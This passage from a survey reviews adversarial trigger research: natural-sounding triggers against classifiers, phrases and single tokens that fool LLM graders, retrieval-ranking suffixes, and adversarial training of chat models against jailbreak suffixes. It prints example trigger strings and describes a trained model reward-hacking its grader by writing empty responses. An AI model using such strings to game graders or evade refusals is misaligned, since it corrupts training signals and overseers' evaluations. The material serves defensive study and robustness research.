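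This argument is limited because all 256 candidates came from a generator of natural text. The correlation therefore covers only phrases that already resemble English and leaves out the strings that the ordinary search finds, which are stronger and less natural. If the candidates had included many of those strings, a trade-off between strength and naturalness would have appeared.

Two other details from the same study count against the general claim. A larger search region, set by *ε*, gave the search more freedom to do damage but made the phrases read worse. The researchers also tried to improve the ordinary search by starting it from 256 random points and applying the same ranking, but neither its success nor its naturalness changed. The ranking works only when some of the candidates are reasonably natural to begin with.

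A second method for natural triggers also has a drawback. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, used BERT to write the trigger. Starting with a row of blanks, they repeatedly picked a position at random, had BERT propose a word that fitted the rest, and kept or rejected the word according to its effect on the target classifier. They compared the results with those of the ordinary search on two collections of film reviews: SST-2, where reviews average 17 words, and IMDB, where they average 234.

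| Reviews attacked | Natural trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, negative | 74.0% (9 words) | 84.3% (9 words) |
| SST-2, positive | 80.1% (6 words) | 89.1% (6 words) |
| IMDB, negative | 51.3% (9 words) | 65.2% (9 words) |
| IMDB, positive | 50.1% (16 words) | 57.6% (10 words) |

The percentages are attack success rates among reviews that the model had classified correctly. Natural triggers score between 7 and 14 points lower than ordinary ones. In the last row, the natural trigger is weaker even though it is six words longer. Zhang and colleagues did not vary length systematically, so that comparison does not show how many words a natural trigger would need to match an ordinary one.

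Their human raters preferred the natural trigger in 78.6% of comparisons when it stood alone and 71.4% when it came with a review. The preference is about as strong as in the study by Song and colleagues, but this result is based on only 50 pairs. Some of the triggers also contain plain praise or criticism, such as "absolutely amazing enjoyable" and "unfunny", so part of their strength comes from changing the review's overall opinion.

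### Rewarding likely words during the search

An attacker can add a reward for natural sequences to the ordinary search instead of relying on a text generator. Xu and Wang (2024) did this in *LinkPrompt* with triggers of three, five and seven tokens. They attacked prompt-based classifiers, which label a text by filling in a blank. For a film review, the model reads the review followed by "It was ___." and chooses between "good" and "bad". The trigger goes between the review and this phrase.

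Their search minimises a sum of two parts, $\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{sem}$. The first part is low when the model fills blanks wrongly, and the second is low when each trigger token is a likely continuation of the ones before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sem} = -\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m} p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

When the weight *α* is zero, this is the ordinary search. Xu and Wang report that raising it generally makes the triggers more natural but less successful.

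The formula averages probabilities, whereas GPT-2 loss averages their logarithms, so the two can disagree about how natural a trigger is. Suppose a four-token trigger has one continuation with a probability of 0.9 and two with a probability of 0.0001. The average is 0.3, which is a good score, but the perplexity of the continuations is about 480. The search can therefore score well with one familiar pair of words and choose the other words for the damage they do. The published triggers fit this pattern. "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" and "Drink psychologists Researchers Say Mandatory Testing Is" contain recognisable fragments of web pages but make no sense as a whole.

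Longer triggers were stronger on almost every task when found with the ordinary search. Adding the reward for naturalness shrank that advantage, and five-token triggers did about as well as ordinary seven-token ones. Xu and Wang suggest that an attacker can shorten a trigger by making its tokens fit together better. The result for film reviews was the opposite, as natural triggers there needed more words. However, Xu and Wang tried several weights for the natural triggers and only one setting for the ordinary ones, which gave the best natural result more chances to be lucky.

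They also tested the triggers on BERT, which the search had not used, and reported a success rate for each weight and dataset. The table averages these rates over six datasets. The natural column uses the three weights they tried at every length.

| Tokens | Ordinary triggers | Natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.8% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| 7 | 49.1% | 52.7% |

Natural triggers are almost 19 points weaker than ordinary ones at three tokens and no weaker at five or seven. As in the film-review results, they compare worst with ordinary triggers when they are short. However, the ordinary triggers transfer best at three tokens, even though longer ones were stronger against the model they came from, so the 60.8% may be partly due to chance.

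To measure naturalness, Xu and Wang asked ChatGPT whether a text with their trigger was more natural than one with an ordinary trigger of the same length. On news stories, theirs won 52% of the comparisons at three tokens, 77% at five and 61% at seven. On film reviews, it won about 90% at every length. Five tokens gave the highest rate on all four datasets they tested. These rates alone don't show how length affects stealth, because each comparison was with an ordinary trigger of equal length, and a high rate at five tokens could mean that the ordinary trigger was especially bad. The prompt also always listed the ordinary trigger first, so any tendency to favour the second option would have raised the scores. Xu and Wang acknowledge as a limitation that human evaluators found their triggers lacking in naturalness.

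*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) describes a similar attempt to make dialogue systems produce toxic replies. Adding a language-model loss to the search did not guarantee fluent triggers there either. As an alternative, the study generated a collection of one-word triggers and selected from it, because one extra word barely harms a message's fluency.

### One word inside a new sentence

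Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, also used one-word triggers, because longer ones would have been harder to fit into a well-formed sentence. They attacked a fact-checking model based on RoBERTa, which classifies whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Its F1 score was 0.866 without a trigger.

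The ten best single words for each kind of error lowered the score to 0.602 on average. When the aim was to make supported claims look refuted, the score fell from 0.938 to 0.060. But many of the strongest words were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody", which can turn a true claim into a false one. In those cases, "refuted" is the right answer, so the attack has not caused an error.

To separate real errors from such cases, Atanasova and colleagues added a second model to the search, which scored how close the altered claim stayed to the original in meaning, and the search now had to keep the two close. The overall score under attack rose to 0.763, and the score for supported claims rose from 0.060 to 0.702. Changes in meaning may therefore account for up to three fifths of the overall damage and nearly three quarters of the damage to supported claims. The true shares could be lower,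 because the new requirement could also have ruled out strong words that leave the meaning alone. The similarity model also mistakenly let through "never", which changes a claim's meaning and still cut the score on supported claims to 0.048.

Adding one word to the claims raised their average perplexity under a language model only slightly, from 11.9 to 13.0, whether or not the search was designed to preserve meaning. By this measure, very short triggers are stealthy even without any effort to disguise them. People might still notice them, since a stray "nobody" at the start of a sentence is easy to see.

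In the last step of the attack, Atanasova and colleagues made the trigger word fit by generating a new sentence around it. They trained GPT-2 to write a claim from a piece of evidence and five suggested trigger words, and kept only claims that contained at least one of those words. Given "already" and evidence about the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry, GPT-2 wrote that Henricus Van't Hoff "was already awarded the Nobel Prize", which the fact-checking model got wrong. Another claim made less sense, stating that Uganda "is against the African Great Lakes region".

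Two annotators rated the claims for quality from 1 to 5 and labelled them, and a third person settled disagreements about the labels. Claims built from the meaning-preserving triggers averaged 4.63 for quality, and the model's F1 score on them was 0.635. Claims built from the other triggers averaged 4.33, and the model's F1 score was 0.534. The more natural set was therefore less damaging, though both caused many errors. Atanasova and colleagues do not report a comparison with claims that GPT-2 wrote around random words, so some of the errors may come from GPT-2's writing style or from awkward claims rather than from the trigger word.

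This attack is less convenient than a universal trigger because the attacker has to generate and check a new claim each time, but it leaves no separate phrase for a reader to notice.

### Three fluent words that change the review

Arockiaraj and colleagues reported triggers that appear to be short, natural and strong. They kept the gradient search and three-word length used by Wallace and colleagues, added the part-of-speech filter and the penalty for GPT-2 perplexity, and carried forward five candidates at each step. Triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" cut accuracy on positive film reviews to as little as 4%, compared with 8.6% for the best trigger from the unfiltered search. On negative reviews, "wondrously radiant vitality" and a similar phrase cut accuracy to 12%, compared with 9.3% for the unfiltered search.

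The filter can't have caused the improvement on positive reviews, because it only removes options. The unfiltered search could have chosen "irredeemably disgusting garbage" but didn't find it. The wider search probably helped, and luck may have too. On negative reviews, the fluent triggers were about three points weaker.

These triggers seem to lower accuracy much further than the three-word natural triggers of Song and colleagues, which left it at 43% on positive reviews and 20% on negative ones. The comparison is uneven, though, because the earlier studies excluded opinion words, while these triggers are insults and compliments that could also change a person's judgement of the review. The study shows that opinion words easily form fluent phrases, which makes them attractive to an attacker who doesn't mind changing what the review says.

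A test without gradients supports this explanation. The researchers drew candidate words at random, applied the same filters, and found "next worthless misbegotten". This trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 9.0%, close to the result of the unfiltered gradient search. When opinion words are allowed, an attacker needs to know very little about how the model works.

Some of the reviews that survived the attack began with a complaint and ended with praise, such as "hardly a masterpiece, but it introduces viewers to a good charitable enterprise". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the model gives more weight to what follows words like "but" and "still". The insult in front of such a review would then get less weight, like the complaint after it.

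The study has no human ratings, and it reports accuracy on the development set but not on the separate test set. Its filters check whether the three words fit together, but not whether they fit the review. For example, "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is good English, but a reader would wonder why it comes just before a recommendation.

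## Automatic graders and document search: what the first five tokens achieve

Language models now mark exams, rank chatbots and provide rewards for training other models, so people could cheat with a phrase that raises the mark of any text. Two common grading methods are absolute scoring, in which the model gives a single text a mark, for instance from 1 to 5, and comparative grading, in which it chooses the better of two texts.

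Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, attacked both kinds of grading by adding phrases of one to four words to the end of a text. Their absolute score averages the possible marks, weighting each mark *k* by the probability *P* that the model gives it:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, P(k \mid x)$$

A model that gives probabilities of 0.2 to a mark of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5 scores the text at 4.1, the weighted average. For comparisons, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities, because models often favour a text for its position. If the model prefers a text with a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the text scores 0.65.

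The texts came from SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles, and TopicalChat, which has six machine-written replies to each of 60 conversations. The researchers searched for phrases on a fifth of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a fairly small model with three billion parameters. The search tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average result most, then chose the next word the same way, with the first already in place. Each longer phrase therefore contains the shorter ones, so a difference between two lengths comes only from the added words, unlike in most of the classifier experiments. However, the search never goes back to improve an earlier word.

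| Text and quality graded | Method | No phrase | 2 words | 4 words | Average rank with 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | Score | 3.73 | 4.44 | 4.74 | 1.03 of 16 |
| Summaries, consistency | Score | 3.88 | 4.22 | 4.35 | 1.71 of 16 |
| Replies, overall | Score | 2.93 | 4.12 | 4.63 | 1.07 of 6 |
| Summaries, overall | Comparison | 50.00% | 46.48% | 51.34% | 7.96 of 16 |
| Summaries, consistency | Comparison | 50.00% | 52.62% | 57.10% | 6.32 of 16 |
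| Replies, overall | Comparison | 50.00% | 53.34% | 53.94% | 3.16 of 6 |
| Replies, continuity | Comparison | 50.00% | 49.76% | 54.06% | 3.12 of 6 |

Ranks allow a fairer comparison because scores and percentages have different scales. Without an adversarial phrase, the average rank is 8.5 among 16 summaries and 3.5 among six replies. A four-word phrase moves almost any text to first place under absolute scoring, but improves its rank by about two places at most under comparative grading.

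Longer phrases raised absolute scores more, but each added word contributed less than the one before. The overall score for replies rose from 2.93 to 3.61 with one word, 4.12 with two, 4.42 with three and 4.63 with four. Each word closed roughly a third of the remaining gap to 5, so the later words look weaker mainly because there was less left to gain.

The phrases for absolute scoring consist mostly of praise. The phrase for overall reply quality is "informative supercomplete impeccable ovated". A human marker would be unlikely to miss even these few words at the end of a text.

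Raina and colleagues suggest two reasons why absolute scoring is easier to attack than comparison. In absolute scoring, the phrase only has to turn the text into an unfamiliar kind of input that the model happens to score highly, whereas in a comparison it has to make the text rank above another text whose content keeps changing. Each comparison is also run in both orders, so the same phrase must push the model towards answering "A" in one order and "B" in the other. To test this second explanation, the researchers kept the attacked text in one position and repeated the search. When it always came second, a four-word phrase improved the average rank of summaries only from 8.5 to 7.06, so the double ordering explains little of the resistance. The first explanation remains untested.

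Specialised training can also make absolute scoring more robust. When the researchers searched directly on UniEval, a model trained to grade summaries, four words raised its fluency score only from 0.74 to 0.77 and lowered its coherence score from 0.78 to 0.61. A search can lower a score because it must add a word even when every word would reduce the score.

### Shorter phrases often worked better on GPT-3.5

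A student or a chatbot developer rarely has access to the grader's inner workings. Raina and colleagues therefore tried the phrases from FlanT5 on three larger models, with these average scores:

| Grader, text and quality | No phrase | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, replies, overall | 2.57 | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.61 | 2.36 |
| GPT-3.5, replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.85 | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.32 |
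| Llama 2, replies, overall | 2.32 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Llama 2, summaries, overall | 3.74 | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.24 | 4.44 |
| Mistral, replies, overall | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Mistral, replies, continuity | 2.01 | 3.30 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Mistral, summaries, overall | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.83 |

The fourth word strengthened the phrase for overall reply quality on FlanT5, but on GPT-3.5 it turned a gain of about one point into a small loss. The continuity phrase worked best on GPT-3.5 with only its first word, "continuous", and weakened with each added word.

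Raina and colleagues tentatively suggest that longer phrases overfit FlanT5, so the later words are tuned to quirks of that model. GPT-3.5 might also mark down replies that end in odd words such as "ovated", and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model, since Llama 2 gave summaries its highest marks with the four-word phrase.

The paper prints the same continuity figures for GPT-3.5 and FlanT5. They almost certainly belong to GPT-3.5, which gave whole-number scores to 48 replies from each dialogue system. Each system's average should therefore be a multiple of 1/48, and every printed average matches one to two decimals. FlanT5's scores were weighted averages, and its other results don't follow this pattern. The first table therefore omits FlanT5's continuity score, which the paper gives as 4.32 with four words.

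In the detailed results, Llama 2's average scores never exceeded 4.44 and Mistral's never exceeded 3.30, although according to the paper's introduction the phrases made both models and ChatGPT return the maximum score whatever the text. But a cheat may not need the maximum to outrank other replies. Adding two words raised Llama 2's overall score for replies only to 3.37, but the altered replies had an average rank of 1.04 out of six because the unaltered ones all scored about 2.3.

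### Detecting two words and four words

Raina and colleagues also tested a filter that flags a text when a language model, in this case Mistral-7B, finds it too improbable. Half of the test texts carried a phrase. Precision *P* is the share of flagged texts that really carried one, recall *R* is the share of attacked texts that the filter flagged, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

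The F1 scores below follow from the printed precision and recall.

| Phrase found for | 2 words: precision / recall | 2 words: F1 | 4 words: precision / recall | 4 words: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 63.5% / 79.4% | 70.6 | 67.9% / 81.9% | 74.2 |
| Summaries, overall | 53.9% / 98.8% | 69.7 | 64.7% / 81.3% | 72.1 |
| Replies, continuity | 66.2% / 84.4% | 74.2 | 74.8% / 79.5% | 77.1 |
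| Replies, overall | 75.2% / 78.8% | 77.0 | 78.5% / 85.1% | 81.7 |

For the two-word continuity phrase, the paper reports an F1 of 81.7, which doesn't match the precision and recall it gives. This error makes the shorter phrase look easier to detect than the longer one. With the correct figure of 74.2, the four-word phrase is easier to detect in all four pairs, by two to five points.

This supports the claim that shorter triggers are stealthier, but detection was poor at both lengths. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 66.7, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. On the two-word phrase for overall summary quality, the filter scored only three points higher, and it flagged about 85% of the genuine summaries. Even in its best result, it flagged 23% of the genuine replies. The researchers also picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test texts, so a filter in real use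 would probably do worse.

An attacker seeking a high continuity score from GPT-3.5 faced no trade-off between strength and stealth, because the two-word phrase scored higher than the four-word one (4.60 against 4.32) and was slightly harder to detect.

### A single symbol in place of an answer

Some graders also receive a correct reference answer and only have to check whether a response matches it, which should be easier. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many models still approved responses containing no answer. The researchers discovered the problem by accident while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. In 94% of its responses, the model being trained wrote only "Thought Process:" instead of solving the problem. The grader marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

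The researchers then tested ten such strings on five sets of questions. The table shows how often five graders approved each of five strings as an answer to questions from MATH, a collection of secondary-school competition problems.

| Entire response | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 29.0% | 8.5% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 92.4% |
| ":" | 10.0% | 6.4% | 53.6% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
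| "Solution" | 35.9% | 9.9% | 32.2% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| "Thought process:" | 22.3% | 10.8% | 23.8% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 42.6% | 15.2% | 44.5% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Length has no consistent effect here. The seven-word sentence fooled GPT-4o and o1 most often, while a blank space fooled Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 most often. The kind of question matters more for some graders. Averaged over all ten strings, Claude 4 Sonnet approved 25.6% of the empty responses on MATH but 0.7% on a set of questions from many subjects.

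Larger graders were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and few false approvals, while those with 32 and 72 billion approved more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model's false approvals on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%, which fits this explanation. On open-ended reasoning questions, where graders often need to see the question to judge an answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

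Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was an unreliable defence. Across the five sets of questions, it lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false approval rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to a grader's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader approved only 0.1% of the empty responses, although none of the ten test strings appeared in its training data.

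### Replacing an answer or adding to it

In these tests, the string was the whole response, unlike a trigger hidden in a longer text. Anyone who reads the response can see that it contains no answer, so the danger is in automated training, where nobody may read the responses.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested the same kind of string both ways. They used each grader's own word predictions to generate strings of one to seven tokens. When the strings replaced the response, more than 90% of questions had at least one string from a large collection that fooled the grader, in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. For the MATH problems and Llama 3.3 70B, that collection held 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was much lower, at 30.3%.

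When the researchers instead appended the strings to a wrong solution, the success rate fell to 58.1% on Omni-Judge (a specialised mathematics grader), 27.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, therefore treats the rates above 90% as an upper bound. Appending the strings is closer to the method of Raina and colleagues, whose phrases also left the original text in place.

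Success did not rise steadily with the number of tokens, and Li and colleagues conclude that a string's meaning matters more than its length. The strings are also much more natural than those from gradient-guided searches, with perplexities between about 1 and 100 instead of a million or more, so a filter for improbable text would be unlikely to flag them.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the grader. In five of ten runs on MATH, the grader rewarded at least 200 wrong responses. Across these runs and ten more on easier problems, 88% of the wrongly rewarded responses were empty, the shortest response possible. After the researchers retrained the grader on their strings, no run reached 200 wrongly rewarded responses.

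### How graders fare in late 2026

The most recent audit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), found large differences between graders. It tested seven open models on 471 mathematics problems with 14 kinds of empty or evasive response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. xVerify, a small model trained to check answers, accepted none of them on more than 0.4% of problems. But R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The model it came from accepted them on 13% and 37%, although it was less accurate on ordinary answers.

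A grader's weakness only matters in training if the model being trained finds it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which a model produces each string by the rate at which the grader accepts it. If a model writes a string in 2% of its 256 responses per training step and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, the string brings about three rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to cheat, it first exploited the string with the highest expected number of rewards. The string the grader accepted most often was exploited first in only six of them. In two further runs, the model exploited "{" before "Thought process:", even though the grader accepted "{" less often (69% of the time against 86%), because the researchers had trained the model to produce "{" more often.

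Using several graders may help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models make such similar errors that together they are worth only about two independent votes. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on graders that check text for harmful content. These attacks insert separators or emojis into words, splitting the words into unfamiliar tokens that the grader has trouble recognising as harmful.

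The newest graders can be almost immune to single-token responses, but being recent or accurate doesn't guarantee that a grader is safe. Lyu and colleagues and Li and colleagues audited only open models, so the figures for commercial graders still come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested models from 2025 or earlier.

### The five-token plateau in document search

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer a question. The search component turns the question and every document into embeddings and returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) adds tokens to the end of the question so that an irrelevant document of the attacker's choice rises in the results. It needs no gradients because it keeps a group of candidate suffixes, combines them and retains the better ones. It searches for a new suffix for every pair of question and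 document, so the suffixes are not universal triggers. The attacker also has to alter the question, which is harder to arrange than editing a web page.

To study length, Wang and Yu started with documents ranked 800th and tried to bring them into first place or the top ten. They measured the average number of places gained with a suffix of *L* tokens, and from this the marginal gain, which is the benefit of the last token added:

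$$\text{marginal gain}(L) = \text{places gained}(L) - \text{places gained}(L-1)$$

A token's marginal gain is the number of extra places a document rises when that token is added. If two tokens raised a document by 600 places and three raised it by 680, for example, the third token's marginal gain would be 80. On all three datasets, which cover web searches, financial questions and general knowledge, the marginal gain fell steeply after the second token and was close to zero by the fifth. Further tokens brought little benefit or did slight harm.

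Wang and Yu found this plateau using the same maximum number of search steps at every length, but the number of possible suffixes grows from 30,522 with one token to about 26 billion trillion with five. There may therefore be stronger long suffixes that the search did not have enough steps to find.

Another experiment suggests that search effort matters a lot. One version of the attack always used five tokens, while another started with one token and added more only when it stopped making progress. On questions about scientific claims, the growing version brought the chosen document into the top ten 57.3% of the time with an average of 2.3 tokens, compared with 46.9% for the five-token version. But the growing version also used more than twice as many search steps, so this result doesn't show that two tokens are inherently better than five.

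The curve may also flatten because a document that starts in 800th place can rise by at most 799 places. In a separate test on the web-search data, even five random tokens brought the chosen document into the top ten 76% of the time, leaving little room for longer suffixes to do better. Random tokens may have worked this well partly because the search component was a basic version of BERT without special training for document search. Systems with such training could need longer suffixes.

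The suffixes are short but conspicuous. One adds "rotary sprung awake prosecuted jessica" to a question about collagen. Wang and Yu nevertheless describe their suffixes as nearly indistinguishable from genuine input, because a detector based on RoBERTa caught less than 1% of the altered questions when set to flag 2% of genuine ones. Their other detection result suggests that altered and genuine questions can be distinguished. The detector rated the altered question as more suspicious in only about 20% of random pairs, whereas guessing would give 50%. Reversing its scores would raise that to about 80%.

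## Training chat models on short suffixes to resist long ones

Retraining on examples of an attack made a small grader almost immune to empty responses, and the same idea can protect chat models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a suffix added to the end of a request can make a model comply anyway. This kind of attack is known as a jailbreak. Adversarial training defends against it by training the model on attacks against itself, in a repeated cycle:

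1. Find suffixes of a chosen length that make the current model likely to comply with harmful requests.
2. Train the model to refuse those requests even with the suffixes attached.
3. Train it on ordinary questions as well, so that it doesn't start refusing everything.
4. Find new suffixes, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

Searching for the suffixes makes this training slow. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained each model for 125 rounds with eight harmful requests per round, which takes 1,000 separate searches. The table shows how many hours the training took with suffixes of three lengths.

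| Model | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 10.2 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.9 | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 11.7 | 18.4 |

Each extra suffix token adds about 14 minutes to training on Vicuna-7B. At that rate, training on 120-token suffixes would take about 36 hours. Longer suffixes also need more memory. An attacker can choose any length, so a defender needs to know whether the training suffixes have to be as long as the longest attack suffix.

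### The square-root relation

Fu and colleagues conclude that chat models can learn to resist long adversarial suffixes by training on much shorter ones. Training on suffixes of a length proportional to the square root of *M* is enough to resist suffixes of a length proportional to *M*.

The relation describes only how the required training length grows with attack length, so it doesn't show that 10 tokens of training are enough against a 100-token attack. Tests might show, for example, that training on 20-token suffixes gives good protection against 100-token ones. A 400-token attack is four times as long, so the same protection should need training suffixes only twice as long, or 40 tokens.

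The relation comes down to one ratio between the length of the attack, *M*<sub>test</sub>, and the length used in training, *M*<sub>train</sub>:

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

A higher ratio should mean a more vulnerable model. With a 100-token attack and 20-token training suffixes, *r* is √100/20 = 0.5. Doubling the attack to 200 tokens raises the ratio by a factor of about 1.41, to 0.71, while doubling the training length to 40 halves it to 0.25. Adding a token in training therefore lowers the ratio more than adding a token to the attack raises it, as long as the training suffixes are shorter than the attack.

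### What the proof covers

The mathematical proof concerns a linear transformer, which is much simpler than a chat model. It has a single layer of attention and lacks the non-linear steps of a real transformer. Its prompt is a list of *N* solved examples, each with *d* numbers and an answer calculated from them by a fixed linear rule. The model has to use these examples to work out the answer for a new case. The attacker adds *M* more examples to the end of the list and can shift the numbers in each by a limited amount, but can't change the answers.

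Fu and colleagues prove that the trained model's squared prediction error under attack is at most

$$C\left(d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2 r^4\right)$$

where *C* is a fixed constant and *r* is the ratio defined above. Only the last term depends on suffix length. Making the attack four times as long multiplies this term by 16, and doubling the training length divides it by 16 again.

The powers differ because of how the model combines examples. It averages over all *N* + *M* of them, so the possible damage grows with the square of the suffix's share of the input, *M*/(*N* + *M*). Added to a prompt of 40 examples, a suffix of 10 has a share of 20% and a suffix of 20 has a share of 33%, so the squared share rises from 0.04 to 0.11. Adversarial training reduces the model's weights, which makes it less sensitive to all the examples, and it reduces them more when the training suffixes have a larger share.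 Because the error depends on the square of the weights, it varies with the fourth power of the training share but only the second power of the attack's share.

The squared share can never exceed 1, so extra length adds little once the suffix is much longer than the prompt. Longer attacks therefore have diminishing returns in theory as well, at least for this simple model.

The result is an upper bound on the error, so it shows that short training suffixes can be enough but not that even shorter ones would fail. Because the real training objective was too hard to solve exactly, Fu and colleagues analysed a simplified one that is always at least as large. The first two terms of the bound do not depend on the length of the training suffixes. The last term contains *N*², so the square-root relation compares attacks on prompts of the same length. If the prompt grew along with the suffix, the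 bound would rise even if the defender followed the rule.

### Tests on chat models

Fu and colleagues then trained the five chat models in the table above, all open models from 2023 and 2024, on suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They attacked each version with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens, searching separately for suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model labelled any of ten responses harmful.

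They also trained a larger model, Vicuna-13B, on two suffix lengths. Its results, which are the easiest to read, show the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided attack that also generated the training suffixes.

| Tokens in the attack | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 30% | 11% |
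| 40 | 96% | 53% | 6% |
| 60 | 98% | 55% | 6% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 8% |
| 120 | 98% | 68% | 7% |

How much a longer suffix strengthens an attack depends heavily on the model's defence. On the unprotected model, length hardly matters because five-token suffixes already succeed on 92% of requests. After training on five-token suffixes, the success rate is 11% for attacks of that length but climbs to about 70% for longer ones. Training on 20-token suffixes keeps it at 12% or below at every length, including attacks six times as long as those used in training.

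Two of these results allow a direct check of the square-root relation. The ratio is 0.45 both for a five-token attack on the model trained with five tokens and for an 80-token attack on the model trained with 20. The success rates were 11% and 6%, a difference that chance could produce with 100 requests. A 20-token attack on the first model succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 6% for the 80-token attack on the second. Both attacks are four times the training length, so their success rates should have been about equal if training length had to grow in direct proportion to attack length.

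These figures also fit a simpler rule. In the last column, attack success doesn't rise with suffix length, so training on 20 tokens might be enough against any suffix of up to 120 tokens. A proper test of the square-root rule would need suffixes long enough to start working again on the model trained with 20 tokens.

### How closely success follows the ratio

On the five smaller models, Fu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ratio *r* and the attack's success rate across all 48 combinations of training and attack length. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The second attack, BEAST, was not used in training.

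| Model | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The relation is strong for the attack used in training and weaker for the unfamiliar one, and for BEAST on Llama-3-8B it isn't statistically significant. A third attack gave correlations of about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 but zero on Llama 3. Two other suffix attacks showed little correlation on most models, mainly because adversarial training had cut their success to almost nothing, leaving no variation to correlate with length.

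When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on BEAST suffixes instead, the correlations were significant for both GCG and BEAST attacks. Training on 30-token BEAST suffixes cut attack success from nearly 100% to around 20% at every attack length.

The high correlations support the theory's general claim that longer attacks do more damage and longer training suffixes give more protection, but they are weak evidence for the square root itself. Other ratios, such as attack length divided by training length, also rise with attack length and fall with training length, so they would probably correlate with attack success too. Fu and colleagues report correlations only for the square-root version. The proof also concerns errors in predicting a number, and no formula converts such an error into the chance that a chat model complies with a harmful request.

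Some detailed results go against the theory. On Mistral-7B, BEAST's average success rate was 10% after training with 20-token suffixes and 18% after training with 30-token ones, and it was higher after the 30-token training at all eight attack lengths. On Llama-3-8B trained with 30-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on 11% of requests with five-token suffixes but only 1% with 120-token ones. Llama-3-8B may have learned to recognise long suffixes better than short ones, though each figure comes from a single training run.

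Other research on chat models also gives mixed evidence about length. *LARGO* (2025) found that success rose from 13% to 65% as suffixes grew from 50 to 300 tokens, while perplexity did not rise steadily. A 2025 audit of defences against prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model processes) found that universal suffixes of 25 and 30 tokens did worse on unseen examples than one of 20 tokens.

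The *LARGO* result matters for the defence because Fu and colleagues tested only attacks of up to 120 tokens. If the square-root relation holds for longer attacks, defending against 300 tokens rather than 120 would require training suffixes about 1.6 times as long, for instance 32 tokens instead of 20.

### What short training protects and what it costs

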